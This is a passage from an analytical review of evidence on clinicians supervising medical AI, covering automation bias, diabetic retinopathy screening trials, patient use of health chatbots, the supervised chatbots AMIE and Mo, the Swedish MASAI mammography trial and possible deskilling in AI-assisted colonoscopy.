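The light detects errors equally well in both columns. But in the second, a doctor who investigates every red light will find nothing wrong six times out of seven, and may start ignoring the lights. A warning that works well in a trial with many planted errors could therefore fail in a hospital where the AI makes fewer errors.

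Fatigue would make this worse. The sessions with written cases in Pakistan and the US lasted 60 to 75 minutes, and the physicians had no ward to run or patients waiting. A radiologist near the end of a long shift may be less willing to read an explanation, or may enter a hasty first opinion just to see the AI's answer. A first opinion protects against automation bias only if the doctor has put some thought into it.

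The remedies may also work differently with real patients, and only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings.

Only one of the 45 studies examined how clinicians' use of AI changed over time, so there is little evidence on whether any remedy has a lasting effect. Physicians might get better at interpreting a traffic light as they learn how often it is wrong. They might also stop checking the AI's output when the light is green, and the warning system would then cause automation bias itself.

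## Evidence from AI in routine care

In surveys, few people want medical AI without a clinician, but many use it that way when it is quicker or easier to get than an appointment. Studies of routine care show what patients choose when the decision affects their own care, and how clinicians supervise an AI when researchers haven't inserted its mistakes.

### Eye screening in a diabetes clinic

Regular eye exams can catch diabetic retinopathy early enough to prevent blindness, but many young people with diabetes miss them. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI exam during an ordinary diabetes appointment would help. The randomised trial, ACCESS, had 164 participants aged 8 to 21 at two sites in Baltimore.

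In the AI group, a camera operator photographed each participant's retinas, and a system called IDx-DR reported within a minute whether they needed to see a specialist. In the other group, a coordinator explained why an eye exam mattered, gave participants a guide to getting one, and referred them to an optometrist or ophthalmologist.

All 81 people in the AI group completed the exam. In the referral group, 18 of 82 (22%) did so within six months.

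Much of this difference probably comes from convenience. Patients often miss screening because they don't realise they need it, can't find time for another appointment or have no transport. The coordinator dealt with the lack of awareness in the referral group, but only the AI group avoided the extra trip. An eye doctor in the same clinic might also have examined nearly everyone, so the trial doesn't show that patients preferred the AI to a human.

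Few patients objected to the AI strongly enough to refuse it. Only six of the 170 eligible people declined to join the trial. Even if all six declined because of the AI, 96% were willing to take part knowing they might get an AI exam.

A teenager can complete the exam without trusting the result. Wolf and colleagues asked about satisfaction rather than trust, and 96% of the AI group were satisfied. When asked about their next exam, 85% said they were likely to choose AI and 57% an eye doctor. Some participants had met the system in an earlier study, which may have made them more favourable. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

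Going to the follow-up appointment is closer to reliance. Of the 25 people the AI referred, 16 (64%) saw an eye doctor within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but the 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the referral group had been advised to get a routine check. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether patients trust an AI's warning more or less than a doctor's.

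A human check could have spared some of the 25 referred participants an unnecessary appointment. IDx-DR was not approved for people under 22, so a retina specialist also read every image for safety. Compared with the specialist's readings, the AI missed no disease but wrongly flagged about a fifth of healthy participants. About 15 of the 25 referrals were therefore false alarms (calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity).

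### When a human check delays the result

Checking each image before giving the patient a result takes time, and patients who wait may be less likely to come back. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in Rwanda, called RAIDERS, that gives some idea of the effect of this delay. An AI first identified everyone who needed a referral. Researchers then randomly assigned 136 of them to get the AI's result immediately and 139 to get a result three to five days later, after human graders had read the images.

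Of those who got the AI's result immediately, 51.5% attended their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that the delay may put off more patients than the human check reassures. The trial can't separate the two effects, because the patients who waited also had a human grader. An immediate result that a human had already checked might have led to the highest attendance. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes plans for a larger trial with 2,364 people, in which the usual human-graded result arrives by phone after two to four weeks.

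Across the six studies in the review, attendance was 24 percentage points higher with AI screening (95% interval 13 to 35). The gains were largest, at 37 and 42 points, where the AI replaced a routine referral for everyone with diabetes. Where it replaced human graders, the gains ranged from about 12 to 24 points. Some clinics also added phone calls, text reminders or education, so the gains can't all be attributed to the AI. Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low, but none of the six studies found patients less likely to attend after AI screening.

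### Chatbots without a clinician

Patients can also consult a general-purpose chatbot that no clinician supervises. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports that 25% of the 5,660 US adults in a late 2025 West Health-Gallup survey had used AI for health information or advice. Most combined it with ordinary care. Among people who had used it in the previous 30 days, 59% had done so to research on their own before seeing a doctor and 56% to do so afterwards.

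However, 14% of these recent users said the AI's information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's other figures. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that just over 66 million adults have used AI for health information, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. Skipping a visit also wasn't necessarily a mistake, because some people may have learned correctly that they didn't need a doctor.

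People can rely on AI advice enough to skip a visit without trusting it much. Of the recent users, 33% trusted the AI's health information, 34% distrusted it, and only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. If everyone answered both questions, at least 10% of recent users skipped a visit because of the AI's advice even though they did not strongly trust its accuracy.

Speed and access help explain why. In the same survey, 71% of recent users wanted answers quickly, 42% wanted help outside normal business hours, 27% didn't want to pay for a visit, and 16% couldn't get access to a provider. Among adults in households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning at least $180,000.

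This behaviour may be compatible with Pew's finding that only 3% of respondents were open to AI making a diagnosis on its own. Pew's respondents could choose human review at no extra cost or delay, whereas someone with a worrying symptom at midnight may have to choose between a chatbot and no advice until morning. They may also see the chatbot's answer as information to weigh up rather than a diagnosis, and they are free to ignore it. They could therefore use a chatbot and still object to a hospital that lets AI diagnose its patients.

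In the Ohio State poll from January 2026, 51% of adults said they had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a health professional (HealthDay, 2026). Yet only 42% were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024. People may be more comfortable with AI when they choose the tool and control how they use it.

The 51% is probably too high. If only a quarter of adults had used AI for health information by the end of 2025, half of all adults can't have made an important health decision with it by January. The Ohio State respondents may have interpreted "AI" more broadly, or they may have been unusually keen on it. Gallup's survey was over five times larger and drew on a panel recruited by random selection, so its lower figure is probably the better estimate of how many Americans use AI for health.

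### Chatbots with a supervising doctor

Two studies measured trust among real patients when a doctor supervised a medical chatbot. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, an LLM-based Google system, at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

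A physician watched each chat live over a video call, with their own camera off, and could stop it if they saw a risk of harm. After the chat, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The doctor who would see the patient then received the transcript and a summary.

Before the chat, after it and after the appointment, patients completed a questionnaire on how useful they thought AI was in general and how much it worried them. Both attitudes improved significantly after the chat and stayed at the new level after the appointment.

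The study had no comparison group, so its results can't be attributed to the supervision. Patients also completed the second questionnaire after talking with the supervising physician, so they may have been responding to the chatbot, the physician or both. They were paid volunteers who knew that someone was watching, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients.

Patients' better opinion of AI in general did not mean that they trusted AMIE. Fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy. Most of the others were neutral or felt unable to judge. Brodeur and colleagues note that these ratings were consistently worse than those from actors who had played patients in earlier tests. Real patients have private information at stake, which may be why imaginary scenarios don't fully capture this kind of distrust.

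*Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) did have a comparison group. The study used a chat service where the health insurer Alan's members in France can ask a doctor questions. Over three weeks in autumn 2024, the researchers randomly divided 926 conversations into two groups. In 474, the patient could choose to start with an AI assistant called Mo or wait for a doctor. In the other 452, only a doctor replied.

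Of the patients who responded to the offer, 81% chose Mo. A doctor had to review each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes and then contact the patient to confirm or add to the advice. Patients rated the conversations as follows:

| Rating | Mo with a supervising doctor | Doctor only |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information (1 to 4) | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Feeling heard and understood (1 to 4) | 3.72 | 3.70 |
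| Clarity of the information (1 to 4) | 3.73 | 3.62 |
| Overall satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.42 |

The differences in clarity and satisfaction were statistically significant, while trust was almost identical. In most of the experiments with imaginary cases, people trusted a doctor who used AI about 0.3 standard deviations less than a doctor alone. Mo's patients had received a helpful answer and heard from a doctor before they gave their ratings, which may have mattered more to them than the label.

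But the result is also compatible with a drop in trust. Patients rated only 17% of the conversations in the Mo group (about 80) and 24% in the doctor-only group (about 110). With so few ratings, the study had only about a 50% chance of detecting a drop of 0.3 standard deviations. Patients who disliked AI could also decline Mo, and those who were unhappy may have left without rating the conversation. Most of the researchers work for Alan, which has an interest in the result.

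Neither study can show how much a doctor's review adds to patients' trust, because every patient who used the AI also had a doctor. None of these field studies randomly assigned patients to AI care with or without a visible review and then measured their trust.

Eye screening would be a practical setting for such a trial. A specialist could quickly check every image, so that all patients received equally safe care, but only a random half would learn about the check when they got their result. Researchers could then ask all the patients how much they trusted the result and record who attended the follow-up appointment.

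### How often supervising doctors step in

Supervising doctors rarely intervened in either chatbot study. Alan's doctors hid three of Mo's 1,265 messages from patients. They rated another 45 as poor but left them visible. In Boston, the physicians stopped none of the 100 chats. They spoke up about three: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming.

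A low rate of intervention can mean that the AI is good or that the review is poor. In the earlier notation (*e* for the AI's error rate, *c* for the share of errors corrected and *w* for the share of correct outputs wrongly changed),

share of outputs overruled = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Suppose doctors overrule 1% of an AI's outputs and never change a correct one. The AI could be wrong in 1% of cases, with the doctors catching every error, or in 10%, with the doctors catching one error in ten. A hospital that records only how often its doctors overrule the AI can't tell which is true. It would need someone else to check a sample of the outputs the doctors accepted.

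Lizée and colleagues relied on the supervising doctors' assessments. The doctors found no inaccuracies in 95% of the conversations and potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one, but nobody independently checked whether they had missed any.

The timing of the review was also a weakness. Mo usually replied within seconds, and patients typically answered about a minute later, but the doctor had up to 15 minutes to review each message. A patient could therefore read bad advice, and perhaps act on it, before a doctor hid it. Alan's doctors could often correct a message only after the patient had read it, so for those messages they were not humans in the loop.

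Brodeur and colleagues checked AMIE's diagnoses. Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions used the patient's records to decide on the most reasonable final diagnosis. AMIE's first suggestion matched it, at least closely, in 55 of 98 cases, and its full list of up to seven included it in 88. Some of AMIE's suggestions were therefore wrong, even though the supervisors stopped no chats. The supervisors were looking for immediate danger, and AMIE presented its suggestions only as possibilities to discuss.

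The doctor at the appointment was responsible for correcting the diagnosis but did not always see what AMIE had said. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, doctors reported having had no chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. A patient who assumed in those cases that the doctor had reviewed the chat would have been wrong. The researchers had to email the transcripts, and a system built into the clinic's records would probably do better. In the other 44 surveys, doctors agreed that they trusted the information from the chat in 64% of cases and disagreed in one.

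The study can't show how often AMIE misled these doctors. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it often rested on the judgement of a doctor who could have read AMIE's list first. If that doctor accepted a wrong suggestion and the patient recovered anyway, the records would show the suggestion as correct. AMIE's accuracy looked somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test. These cases may have been simpler, but automation bias would also produce this difference.

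### Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening shows that clinicians can do well with AI in routine care. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

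Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the software and the radiologists had different jobs:

- The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. As AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains, one radiologist read it if the score was 1 to 9, and two read it if the score was 10.
- The AI also marked suspicious areas on the image, according to Lund University.
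- The radiologists read every mammogram and decided which women to call back for more tests.

The AI therefore determined how much human attention each mammogram received, but it could not clear a woman or call her back by itself.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
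| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from the expert paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. HealthDay's report on the trial gives the rates of cancer between screenings, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives sensitivity and specificity.

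Cancers that appear between screenings, or "interval cancers", are the most important test of safety, because they include those that the radiologists missed. The trial showed, as intended, that AI did not make them meaningfully more common. They were 12% less common with AI (about 82 women compared with 93), but this difference could be due to chance.

The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. AI screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and those also count towards sensitivity. The expert paper favours the first possibility, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

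The radiologists in MASAI did much better than one might expect from the laboratory experiments on automation bias. The AI suggestions in those experiments contained many planted errors, while MASAI used a commercial system and had a second radiologist read the mammograms it scored as most likely to show cancer.

However, the trial only compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. Its results support radiologists and AI working together, but it had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists improved on the AI's decisions or how many of its errors they caught.

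Giving a cancer a low score is an especially important AI error in this arrangement because it removes the second radiologist, and the AI may also fail to mark the cancer for the first. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in records from Norway's screening programme, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The other 13% would have had only one reader in MASAI. Of the cancers that appeared between screenings, 55% had scored below 10.

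The overall results show that this loss did not outweigh the benefits in Sweden. This is less certain elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the evidence of increased detection comes from one randomised trial of one AI system in one country. Programmes where only one radiologist reads each mammogram would also have no second reading to reassign.

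### Colonoscopy after months with AI

Clinicians could become worse at catching errors after working with AI for a while. Sánchez counts colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps. During a colonoscopy, the AI highlights possible polyps on the video as the doctor moves the camera through the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who had become used to this help performed without it.

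Researchers compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. According to the media release on Scimex, the study covered 19 experienced doctors, each of whom had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. All 1,443 colonoscopies in the analysis were done without AI, including those after its introduction. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%).

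HMP Global Learning Network reports that the drop was 6 percentage points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that over-reliance on AI might be part of the cause.

Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed over the same winter could have lowered detection. The later patients may have been healthier in ways that age and sex don't capture, or doctors with lower detection rates may have performed more of the later procedures. After AI was introduced, chance determined which colonoscopies used it. That stopped doctors from saving it for difficult patients, but it did not make the later patients similar to the earlier ones.

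Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The study ended in March 2022, about three months after the AI arrived, which is a short time for someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies to forget how to spot a polyp. They may instead have become less attentive without software to prompt them. If so, their attention might return within days of switching the AI off, without the retraining that lost skill would require. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres first and track unassisted detection at all centres for a year or more.

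A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI may also find fewer of those the AI misses, which would weaken oversight. The Polish study doesn't test this directly, because it counted only procedures done with the AI off. To test it, researchers would need to record the adenomas the AI fails to mark while it is running and see whether doctors find fewer of them over time.
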